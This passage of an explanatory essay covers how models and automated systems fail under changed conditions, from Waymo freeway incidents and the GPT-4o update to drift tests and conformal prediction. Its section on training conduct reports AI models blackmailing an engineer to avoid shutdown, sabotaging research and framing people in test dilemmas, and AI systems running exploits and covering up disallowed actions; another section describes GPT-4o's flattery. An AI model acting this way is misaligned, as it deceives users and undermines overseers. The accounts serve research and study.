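The claim that the best models could not cope with unfamiliar games was fair in March but false eight months later. Some of the improvement may reflect practice, because developers knew the format by then and could train on similar games. Even so, anyone who cites a measured weakness on new tasks should check whether it still holds for current models, because a result from the previous year is probably out of date.

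Astra's two scores differ by nearly 30 points, although the model and benchmark were the same. The difference came from the setup around the model, which for an agent means the harness. A company that tests an agent in one harness and releases it in another has changed the agent's conditions, even if its customers' tasks stay the same. Setup can also distort comparisons between models. Fable led Astra by about nine points on the standard setup, but comparing Fable's standard score with Astra's adapted one would reverse their order.

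### Training that shapes conduct

Training in good conduct can also fail to carry over to new conditions, even when the model remains fully capable. In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from across the industry sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas. In one, models in the Claude 4 family sometimes blackmailed the engineer who was about to shut them down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this largely to a gap in safety training. Nearly all of Claude 4's training in good conduct consisted of conversations with a user, while the dilemmas gave the model tools and let it act on its own.

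To reduce misbehaviour, the researchers tried several ways of training Claude Sonnet 4 on similar dilemmas. They measured how often it misbehaved, averaged over three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Further training | Amount of text (tokens) | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
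| Similar dilemmas, with responses that reason more about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same approach with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

Examples of the right action helped surprisingly little until they included good reasons for it. In the advice data, a person faced the dilemma and the model only had to advise them. Although this situation was quite different from the test, the advice data worked as well as the best of the test-like data, with about 1/28 as much text.

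The model trained on advice also did best in the overall category for misaligned behaviour on a broader automated audit. Training on dilemmas like the tests lowered the test scores but didn't improve results on held-out audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. This kind of training makes the test less useful, because a low score no longer indicates good conduct elsewhere.

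To work, the advice data needed a final preparation step as well as an unfamiliar format. In that step, Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should act and why. Without this rewriting, misbehaviour was 19%, almost as high as with no extra training. The researchers also trained on documents about the constitution, together with fictional stories of AIs behaving well. This cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, though none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. In a smaller experiment on a Haiku-class model, the gains from constitutional documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

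Earlier training can also change what a model learns from the same examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a statement of intended behaviour before fine-tuning them. Two models given identical fine-tuning could then adopt different values, depending on which statement their documents had discussed. This is related to underspecification, because examples of good behaviour don't determine which principle a model should apply to new cases.

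In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design training to reduce ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not optimised for, in audits with several turns of conversation, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Writing from inside Anthropic in December, however, Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reports that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up actions that were not allowed. These problems are compatible with the successes, since Kutasov and colleagues found their best dataset after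 others had failed and acknowledge that their tests cover a limited set of situations. Good generalisation in one search does not reliably predict the results of the next round of training.

### A good average and a bad day on the freeway

Waymo's driverless cars may have the best safety record of any autonomous system that deals with the public. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, which found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

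On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In another incident that month, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were setting up a blockade on Interstate 280. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety", ABC News reported in *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions, and it also stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets. It had offered them in five of its 13 areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026).

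In May the company had paused freeway service in several cities to improve how its cars respond to construction zones, and the department said the Highway 101 incident happened despite earlier restrictions and corrective measures. Road works are familiar, but each site has a different arrangement of cones, signs, vehicles and workers, so cars can handle many closures and still misread the next one.

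The crash record and the ban are consistent, partly because they concern different events. A count of injury crashes excludes a car that drives into a closure and hits nothing, even if it came close to a worker. The analysis also ended in June, before the November incidents.

An average can also hide a high crash rate in rare conditions. Let *p* be the share of miles driven in some rare condition, and suppose for simplicity that human drivers crash equally often everywhere. If the system's crash rate, as a multiple of the human rate, is *a* in ordinary conditions and *b* in the rare one, its overall rate is

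R = (1 − p)a + pb

Suppose that one mile in a thousand is in the rare condition, and that the system crashes there at 20 times the human rate. With *a* at 0.16, R is 0.18, which is 82% fewer crashes than human drivers have. If engineers cut *b* all the way to 0.16, the headline figure would improve only to 84%. (The values of *p*, *a* and *b* are invented, and Waymo's cars may be nothing like this bad near road works.)

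More driving would only slowly show how well a driving system handles closures. If closures took up one mile in every 100,000, then 270 million miles would include only 2,700 miles of them. By a common statistical rule, an event that has not occurred in *n* independent trials could still plausibly have a true rate as high as 3/*n*. Even with no injury crashes in those 2,700 miles, the data could not rule out a rate of one every 900 miles, which is far worse than the rate for human drivers.

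Self-driving cars in a fleet share software, so their mistakes are less independent than those of human drivers. Three cars entered the same closure on Highway 101, and many stalled during a power cut in San Francisco. A fleet with a low average failure rate can therefore still have days when many cars fail at once.

Before Waymo can return to California's freeways, it must give the department evidence that its cars safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. The company could gather that evidence by staging closures on a test track or in simulation, where it can choose how often these rare events occur. It would then have to show that the staged closures resemble the ones its cars will encounter.

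## What goes wrong when the systems around a model change?

Roads, patients and users change regardless of what a model's owner does. The software around the model also changes, usually on purpose. A deployed model takes its inputs from databases and other models, runs on servers that engineers keep adjusting, and passes its outputs to other programs. The system can fail even if each of these parts passes its own tests.

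*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) sums up the problem as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A trained model uses its inputs in combination, so if one input changes, the best way to use the others may change too. Adding an input, removing one or choosing different training data can have the same effect. The paper draws on a Google team's practical experience, so it explains how such failures happen but does not measure how often.

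### How a correction can cause a fault

One of the team's examples is an input that was wrong in a consistent way until somebody fixed it. Suppose a payments company's fraud model gives each payment a score twice as high as it should be, so a payment with a 20% chance of being fraudulent scores 0.4. A second team trains a model on those scores, and it learns to block payments that score 0.4 or higher. Without telling anyone, a third team uses the daily count of blocked payments to decide how many fraud investigators to schedule.

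The first team then corrects its scores, and its own tests show a clear improvement. But a payment now needs a 40% chance of fraud to score 0.4, so the second model lets through payments with a 20% to 40% chance of fraud. The second model's code hasn't changed, and it still passes any test that uses stored scores from before the correction. The number of blocked payments falls, so the company schedules fewer investigators while more fraud gets through.

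Sculley and colleagues call a program like the third team's an undeclared consumer. It creates hidden tight coupling, because the first team cannot warn people it does not know about. They also describe a model that still relies on old product numbers for some items after the company has introduced new numbers. A year later, someone deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, and the model loses an input that everyone thought was obsolete.

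Improving one part of a system can make the whole less accurate. If three models are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors, their majority vote is right about 90% of the time. Suppose engineers then raise the first model's accuracy to 85%, but all its remaining errors fall on cases that the second model also gets wrong. The vote's accuracy drops to 84%. Testing each model separately would not reveal the drop, because the first model has improved and the other two are unchanged.

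### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which people used through ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller account. The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

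A small calculation shows how harmless changes can add up in this way. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while each of two new signals gives the candid answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If engineers add one new signal with a weight of 20%, the candid answer still wins, by 0.74 to 0.66. If they add both, the main signal's weight falls to 60%, and the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. (The numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published its weights.)

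OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares the results, and those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but their concerns were mostly about tone and style, and no test in the launch process tracked sycophancy. OpenAI released the new version on the basis of the favourable results and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was a particularly weak check for sycophancy because it partly measured user approval, which flattery tends to increase.

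The company finished releasing the update on a Friday and by Sunday had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. The company reversed the update fairly quickly, but this could not undo what people had already done on the model's advice.

### Faults in the servers and the harness

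A model can also get worse when nobody has retrained it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes three overlapping infrastructure bugs. The first began on 5 August, when a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how requests were spread across servers increased the number sent to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

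The harm was also spread unevenly across users, which the 0.8% average does not show. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, the same user's later requests were likely to go there too, so some people got a run of poor answers while others noticed nothing. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

Another bug appeared when engineers removed a workaround. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, a word or piece of a word. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its software sometimes dropped the most probable token, and it added a workaround. In August 2025, engineers corrected what they believed was the underlying cause, a mismatch in numerical precision, and removed the workaround. They didn't know that the workaround had also been hiding a second bug, in a fast approximate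 method for finding the most probable tokens. The method's output was sometimes entirely wrong, but only with some model set-ups and when the servers processed certain numbers of requests together.

The remaining bug, a misconfiguration, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The three bugs caused different symptoms on different platforms, so user reports did not point to a single cause. Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A model that recovers well may need more sensitive tests, because faults are harder to detect from its final answers. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could examine, and the approximate method's behaviour depended on whether debugging tools were on.

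A later case concerns agents more directly. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces a month of complaints to three changes in the harness and its settings. On 4 March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to reduce delays, but it reversed this trade-off after users objected. The other two changes had effects it did not foresee.

On 26 March, engineers tried to save computation by clearing the agent's old reasoning when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the software do this at every later turn instead of just once, so the agent kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and make odd choices of tool. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests. The bug was also harder to reproduce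 because an unrelated change to the display suppressed it in most command-line sessions.

The bug arose from the interaction between the harness's handling of context, the interface to the model and the model's extended reasoning. Anthropic later asked two models to review the faulty code. Given the other code repositories needed for complete context, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not. This was one retrospective test, but it suggests that a capable reviewer can catch some such bugs if it sees all the parts involved.

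The third change was an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of tests found no problem, but a broader set later included one evaluation on which both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 did 3% worse. Anthropic says the instruction caused the harm in combination with other prompt changes.

### Comparing one version with the next

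Anthropic measured that instruction's effect by removing lines from the prompt. In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that an explanation of a change in behaviour has to consider the earlier model, the later model and the intervention that turned one into the other.

One illustration is an imaginary medical assistant. The original model recommends urgent help in 85% of emergencies, and training on medical facts raises this to 90%. Developers then add a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning, and the rate falls to 20%. Someone who studied only the final version might find that it gives a lot of weight to words such as "mild" and "wait", but they could not tell from this whether it did so before the prompt was added.

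B(Mₜ) is the measured behaviour of version t. A change counts as a shift when B(Mₜ) differs from B(Mₜ₋₁) by more than a chosen threshold, 10 percentage points in this example. Developers also need to compare each version with an older one, because comparing only neighbouring versions can miss gradual change. A rate that fell from 90% to 81%, 72% and then 63% would never cross the threshold.

Testing changes one at a time can miss a fault, whether they are added to the old model or removed from the new one. In the calculation about flattery, adding either new signal to the old model leaves the candid answer ahead, so testing each addition alone misses the problem. Removing either signal from the finished model restores the candid answer and so reveals the problem. But if any one of several changes were enough to cause a fault, removing them one at a time would not reveal it, because the remaining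 changes would still cause it. Testing every combination of ten changes would take 1,024 versions, which is rarely practical when each version needs its own training run.

### When outputs change the data

Sometimes a model changes the conditions it operates in. A prediction is performative when it influences the outcome it predicts. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues brought the term into machine learning in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when people use a model with parameters θ. When a developer retrains on data from D(θₜ), the new model has parameters θₜ₊₁, and releasing it changes the distribution to D(θₜ₊₁).

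Suppose an app forecasts the delay on a road. With no forecast the delay would be 30 minutes, but some drivers avoid the road when the app predicts a long one. If each predicted minute reduces the real delay by *b* minutes, then

actual delay = 30 − *b* × forecast

Each week, the developers set the forecast to the delay they measured the week before. The table shows the results, in minutes, for a weak response (*b* = 0.5) and a strong one (*b* = 1.2).

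| Week | Forecast, weak response | Actual delay | Forecast, strong response | Actual delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 22.5 | 15 | 12 |
| 2 | 22.5 | 18.8 | 12 | 15.6 |
| 3 | 18.8 | 20.6 | 15.6 | 11.3 |
| 4 | 20.6 | 19.7 | 11.3 | 16.5 |

With the weak response, the error halves every week and the forecast settles at 20 minutes. With the strong one, the error grows by a fifth each week and the road swings between quiet and busy. The error shrinks when *b* is below 1 and grows when it is above 1. In both cases, every forecast fits the previous week's data perfectly, so a test on that data would not reveal the growing error. Perdomo and colleagues proved more generally that repeated retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to the model. Their proof assumes a smooth, bowl-shaped loss function, which large neural networks generally do not have.

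A model can also influence which data its developers see. A lender that rejects an applicant never learns whether that person would have repaid, so a mistaken rule about some group of applicants can persist however many times the model is retrained. Sculley and colleagues suggest making some decisions at random, or keeping part of the data free of the model's influence. In the GPT-4o case, users' ratings of the model's answers became part of the reward. This is one pass through a feedback loop, and OpenAI does not report that the loop ran repeatedly.

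Hidden loops are harder to find because they connect separate systems. Sculley and colleagues imagine two investment companies whose models never exchange data. A bug in one model could still change prices, and so change what the other model buys.

### Automated traders in 2010 and 2012

Something similar happened in the flash crash of 6 May 2010. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the official account by staff of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. At 2:32 p.m., with markets already nervous, a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

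The same seller had run a program of similar size once in the previous year, according to The TRADE's *Mutual fund algo was 'flash crash' smoking gun*. That time, the program took account of price and time as well as volume, staff did some of the trading by hand, and the first 75,000 contracts took five hours to sell. On 6 May, the program sold about 35,000 contracts in roughly 13 minutes.

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, absorbed some of the early selling and then began passing contracts among themselves. In one 14-second period they traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold, according to the official report quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Under the 9% rule, the program would respond to that volume by selling about 2,400 more contracts. It used volume to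 estimate how much the market could absorb, but at that moment volume was almost no indication of the number of willing buyers.

The futures fell 5.1% in 13 minutes. An automatic safeguard then paused trading in them for five seconds. Prices steadied, then rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes. The disruption had already spread to other markets, where more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier. Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. They recommend using short pauses more often, because a pause gives slower participants time to return.

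Knight Capital's failure two years later began inside a single firm. The American broker had left an unused function in the program that routed its customers' orders. The function was supposed to stop sending orders once a customer's request had been filled, but engineers had moved the part that kept count and never retested the function. According to Feldman, in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, a technician updating the program in July 2012 failed to copy the new code to one of the servers, and nobody checked.

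On 1 August, orders for a new stock-exchange programme triggered the old function. The SEC found that the router sent more than 4 million orders into the market in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight eventually lost over $460 million. A proper test of that server would have exposed the defect, so the flash crash is a better example of a fault that exists only between components. The Knight case does show how much damage a system with a fast connection to the outside world can do before anyone intervenes.

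The selling program followed a fixed rule, and Knight's router ran old code. Neither case involved a modern learned model. Even so, they show that simple automated systems can drive one another into a loop or act faster than people can respond. It is unclear from these events whether language-model agents trading in the same market would notice the danger sooner or add to it.

### The San Francisco power cut

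On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designs its driverless cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. A car may also ask a remote worker to confirm that it can proceed, and it waits for an answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog. Waymo had adopted the confirmation procedure as a precaution in its early days, and the procedure had worked in smaller outages.

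Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. Waymo says they had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal and answers slowed, which left some cars stopped at junctions. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. But the city's head of emergency management told a hearing in March that problems with the cars began almost immediately, The Voice of San Francisco reported.

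A small rise in demand can make a remote support team that was keeping up fall behind. Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, according to the same report of the hearing. Suppose all 70 were on duty and each request took half a minute, so the team could answer 140 a minute. At 130 requests a minute, waits would stay short. At 150, the queue would grow by ten a minute, and after half an hour 300 cars would be waiting, each for just over two minutes. The request rates are invented, and a real queue would grow more slowly because a waiting car makes no new requests.

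Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area that day. Some had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and over 96% ended with the car driving on. The SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, writes that "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" stalled, but that cannot be right if only 829 were there. Some cars must have stopped more than once. The SFCTA reports that people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times, and that stopped cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires. City staff called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times and were on hold for 53 minutes during one call, so the company's other channel for human help was overloaded too.

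Asking for confirmation at an unlit junction was a sensible precaution for any one car, but hundreds of cars had the same reason to ask at once, and only a limited number of people could answer them. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some of the cars were also blocking one another, which is hard to resolve if the software and the remote staff treat each car separately.

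Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and it can now notify the whole fleet of a regional power cut so that cars don't need to send those requests. These changes address the cause of December's backlog, but not every condition that can affect many cars at once. In July 2026, holiday gridlock in San Francisco left idling Waymo cars with flat batteries, and they blocked traffic for hours, according to *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026).

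A similar queue could form at a company where a small team approves risky actions for thousands of software agents running on the same model, if an outage or a confusing update made many of the agents ask for help at once. This is an inference from a fleet of cars, and the harm might be smaller because a paused agent often blocks nobody. The harm could be serious if a paused agent had locked a shared database, or had withdrawn money from one account but not yet deposited it in another.

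## Can a system tell that conditions have changed?

Operators usually can't compare a model's answers with the right ones straight away, though doing so would soon reveal most harmful shifts. A lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and nobody may ever check a chatbot's answer. Most monitoring therefore relies on the inputs, the model's answers and its stated confidence, which are available immediately.

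### Comparing recent inputs with old ones

A drift test compares a recent sample of inputs with a reference sample from a period when the model worked well. For a single number, such as a patient's age, a common choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. At each value, it compares the share of each sample that falls below that value, and it finds the largest gap between the two shares. If 40% of past patients were under 50 but only 25% of recent ones are, the gap at 50 is 15 percentage points. The test then calculates the p-value, which is the probability that chance alone would produce a largest gap at least as big as the one observed if conditions had not changed. The software raises an alert when the p-value is small, say below 1%.

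The same kind of test works on a model's outputs. In the earlier alarm example, when true cases fell from 10% to 1% of the total, accuracy stayed the same but the share of all cases that set off the alarm fell from 18% to 10.8%. With 10,000 cases in each sample, a drift test on the alarms would easily detect that change, and nobody would have to check which alarms were right.

Drift tests assume that the reference sample covers normal variation and that the cases are independent. If the reference sample comes from July, an ordinary December can look like a shift. If software rescores the same patient every hour, the test counts each near-identical record as a separate case and overstates the evidence. Testing many features also produces false alerts. A company that tests 200 features a day with a 1% threshold should expect about two alerts a day even when nothing has changed.

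A small p-value doesn't mean a large shift. Suppose half of past requests came from phones. With a million requests in each sample, a rise to 50.3% gives a p-value below 0.0001. With only 100 requests in each, a rise to 60% gives a p-value of about 0.15, so the test would miss a much bigger change.

### Harmless and harmful changes

A large shift can also be harmless. Suppose the inputs fall into types, the share of type *i* changes from pᵢ to qᵢ, and the model's error rate on that type stays at eᵢ. Then

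change in overall error = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) eᵢ

A similarity score such as MAUVE can be a poor guide to harm, as it was when Seegmiller and Preum compared user groups with time periods. One reason is that the effect on accuracy depends on which inputs become more common, as well as how much the mix changes. If a model is wrong on 5% of requests from phones and 5% of requests from computers, phone use can jump from 50% to 90% without affecting accuracy. But suppose a hospital's model is wrong on half the scans from a new machine and 5% of its other inputs. If the new machine's scans grow from 0.1% of inputs to 2%, the overall error rate rises by about a sixth, from 5.0% to 5.9%.

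Concept shift can occur without any change in the inputs, so an input monitor can miss it. Suppose a bank's model flags payments that customers must declare to the tax office, and a new law lowers the threshold from £10,000 to £5,000. If 12% of payments lie between the two thresholds, the model's accuracy drops from 100% to 88% as soon as the law takes effect. The payments haven't changed, so a drift test finds nothing. The model's confidence scores also stay the same, and other models trained under the old law still give the same answers. Customers may later split their payments to stay under the new threshold, which would change the inputs, but by then the model will have been making errors for some time.

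A person who knows the new law could find the problem quickly, because a random sample of 25 payments has a 96% chance of including at least one that the model gets wrong. Regularly checking a few recent cases can therefore reveal a problem that no amount of input monitoring would.

### Scores for unfamiliar inputs

A drift test needs a batch of inputs, but a hospital may want to know whether one particular scan is unlike anything in the training data. Researchers call this problem out-of-distribution detection. One approach measures how far the input lies from the nearest training examples, usually in a neural network's internal representation. Another checks the model's highest predicted probability and treats a low value as a sign that the input is unfamiliar. Developers then choose a cut-off, for example one that would flag 5% of ordinary inputs, and send flagged cases to a person.

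The distance method assumes that new inputs end up far from old ones in the representation, but a network trained to tell cats from dogs may discard the details that distinguish a fox from either. The confidence method assumes that the model's confidence is lower on kinds of input that were not in its training data. But a classifier that has to divide its probability between "cat" and "dog" can put nearly all of it on one of them when the input is a fox.

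### Why no detector works for every change

Fang, Li and colleagues proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) that, without restrictions on what inputs may arrive, no method that trains only on old inputs is guaranteed to approach the best possible detector of new ones, however much training data it gets.

One obstacle is that old and new inputs can look the same. Suppose half of the old inputs and half of the new ones are indistinguishable. If new inputs make up 10% of traffic, accepting these shared inputs as old causes errors on 5% of all inputs, while flagging them as new causes errors on 45%. If new inputs make up 90% of traffic, those figures swap. The better choice depends on how common new inputs are, and training data containing only old inputs provide no information about that.

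Detection can be impossible even when old and new inputs don't overlap. Fang and colleagues proved this in a second impossibility result, for detectors from a family of limited complexity. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) dropped that limit and let the method use as much data as it needed. They showed that detection could still be impossible, which disproved a conjecture by Fang's team.

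It is difficult for a system to tell that conditions have changed because its examples of normal conditions have gaps between them. A heart monitor's normal readings might include 61.2 and 61.4. A reading of 61.3 could also be normal, or it could be one that only a faulty sensor produces, and the data fit both possibilities. More readings make the gaps smaller but never close them all.

An extra assumption can make detection possible. For example, if faulty readings are always more than five beats from every normal one, a detector can accept anything within five beats of a past reading and flag the rest. It will never accept a faulty reading, and with enough data it will rarely flag a normal one. Garov and Chaudhuri proved that detection is possible when there is a minimum distance of this kind. It is also possible if old and new inputs don't overlap and one of the two distributions is smooth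 enough that it can't be concentrated in tiny gaps. If the old inputs also lie within a region of known size, a developer can calculate in advance how much data will be enough. Otherwise the method eventually succeeds, but the developer can't know beforehand how much data it will need.

These are worst-case results, so detectors can still be useful. Fang and colleagues' theory supports detection when new images clearly differ from old ones in both content and style. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that existing methods may do well because real data and standard benchmarks are easier than the worst case. In the extended study *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), Fang's team proved similar limits for detectors judged by AUC, which measures how well a detector ranks inputs without choosing a cut-off, so removing the cut-off doesn't avoid the problem. A developer has to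 decide which changes matter and test the detector on those.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Once operators know that inputs have changed, they want to know how much accuracy has fallen. The simplest estimate of current accuracy is the model's average confidence. A calibrated model is right on about 80% of the answers it gives 80% probability, so its average confidence equals its accuracy.

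But a model calibrated on old data may not stay calibrated. The cough model described earlier would still assign a 90% probability that a coughing person is infected even after the disease had become rare.

Error rates can also be estimated from how often two models disagree. Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions, each with error rate *e*, and their errors are independent. They disagree when exactly one is wrong, which happens with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*). If they disagree on 18% of inputs, each is wrong about 10% of the time. If disagreement rises to 32%, the estimated error rate rises to 20%.

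Models that have learned the same shortcut violate the independence assumption. If two models both follow feature B from the earlier example, they never disagree, so the estimated error is zero even though the true error is 50%. Agreement between large language models may also be weak evidence that they are right, given the convergence that Fehlauer and colleagues found. Rosenfeld and Garg's critic reduces this risk but, as shown earlier, does not remove it.

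### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives each prediction a margin of error, with a guarantee about how often the margin is wide enough. Suppose software forecasts how long repairs will take, and its owners want ranges that contain the true time at least 90% of the time. They take nine past repairs that were not in the training data and note how far off each forecast was, in minutes:

1, 2, 4, 5, 7, 8, 11, 14, 20

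The largest error is 20 minutes, so every new forecast becomes a range from 20 minutes below it to 20 minutes above it. A forecast of 60 minutes becomes 40 to 80 minutes.

This gives 90% because, if the next repair is no different from the past nine, its error is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten errors are ranked by size. The true time falls outside the range only if the new error is the largest, which has a one in ten chance. With *n* past cases, the owners would use the *k*-th smallest error, where *k* is 0.9(*n* + 1) rounded up. With 99 cases that is the 90th smallest, so a single extreme error no longer sets the range.

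The guarantee holds however bad the software's forecasts are, though bad forecasts make the ranges wide. It also applies only to the average across all repairs. Ranges that contain the true time for 94% of common repairs and 54% of a rarer kind still reach 90% overall if the rarer kind makes up a tenth of the work.

The argument requires the past and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. Independent draws from one unchanging source satisfy this, but a shift usually breaks it. Suppose 90% of past repairs were easy, with errors spread evenly from 0 to 10 minutes, and 10% were hard, with errors spread evenly from 0 to 40. With plenty of past cases, the margin is about 9.7 minutes. If half of new repairs are hard, that margin covers only 61% of them, while the software still reports 90%.

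Coverage can't fall by more than the total variation distance between the distributions of the old and new errors, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to any event. In this example the distance is 0.3, so coverage is at least 60%. But calculating the distance requires knowing the distribution of the new errors.

Weighted conformal prediction can restore the guarantee under covariate shift. It weights each past case by its type's current share of cases divided by its previous share. Hard repairs get a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and easy ones get 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. The margin that covers 90% of the weighted cases is 32 minutes, which also covers 90% of new repairs. The owners need to know the new mix or estimate it well from unlabelled inputs. The method also assumes that forecasts for each type are as accurate as before. It doesn't work for types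 that never appeared among the past cases.

Adaptive conformal inference drops these assumptions but needs to learn the true outcome after each case. Let mₜ be the miss rate that the software aims for at case *t*, and let eₜ be 1 if the range missed and 0 if it did not. The software then sets

mₜ₊₁ = mₜ + γ(0.1 − eₜ)

where γ is a small step size. After a miss it aims for fewer misses, which widens the next range, and after a success it narrows the range slightly. Adding up these steps over *T* cases gives

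average miss rate = 0.1 + (m₁ − m_{T+1}) / (γT)

Since mₜ can't move far outside the interval from 0 to 1, the last term shrinks as *T* grows, whatever order the cases arrive in. With γ at 0.01 and m₁ at 0.1, the average is sure to be within about 1 percentage point of the target after 10,000 cases, but only within about 9 points after 1,000. The software can therefore miss many times in a row after a sudden shift. It can also meet its target by giving ranges so wide they are useless.

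### Language models that guess

A language model can deal with a question beyond its knowledge by declining to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge by an independent benchmarking firm, measures how often models guess wrongly instead. Its "hallucination rate" is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly correct answers + questions not attempted)

In November 2026 the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, according to the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). For Google's Gemini 4 Argon at high effort it was 4%.

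This rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model gets wrong or declines, so a rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of the model's answers are wrong. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, gets 18 wrong and declines 12. Its rate is 18/30, or 60%, though only about a fifth of the answers it gives are wrong. Another model might answer 20 correctly, get 3 wrong and decline 77. Its rate is about 4%, but it is much less useful.

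The rate is therefore best read alongside a model's knowledge. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the test with 79% of questions right and a net score of 67 (right answers minus wrong ones). That implies about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions, or roughly 57% of the questions it did not get right, which is close to Astra's rate. LFM3-1.7B, a far smaller model, has a rate of only 8%. A model with wide knowledge can also have a low rate. Gemini 4 Carbon's is 4% at medium effort, and at high effort it led the test in late October, as the firm reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

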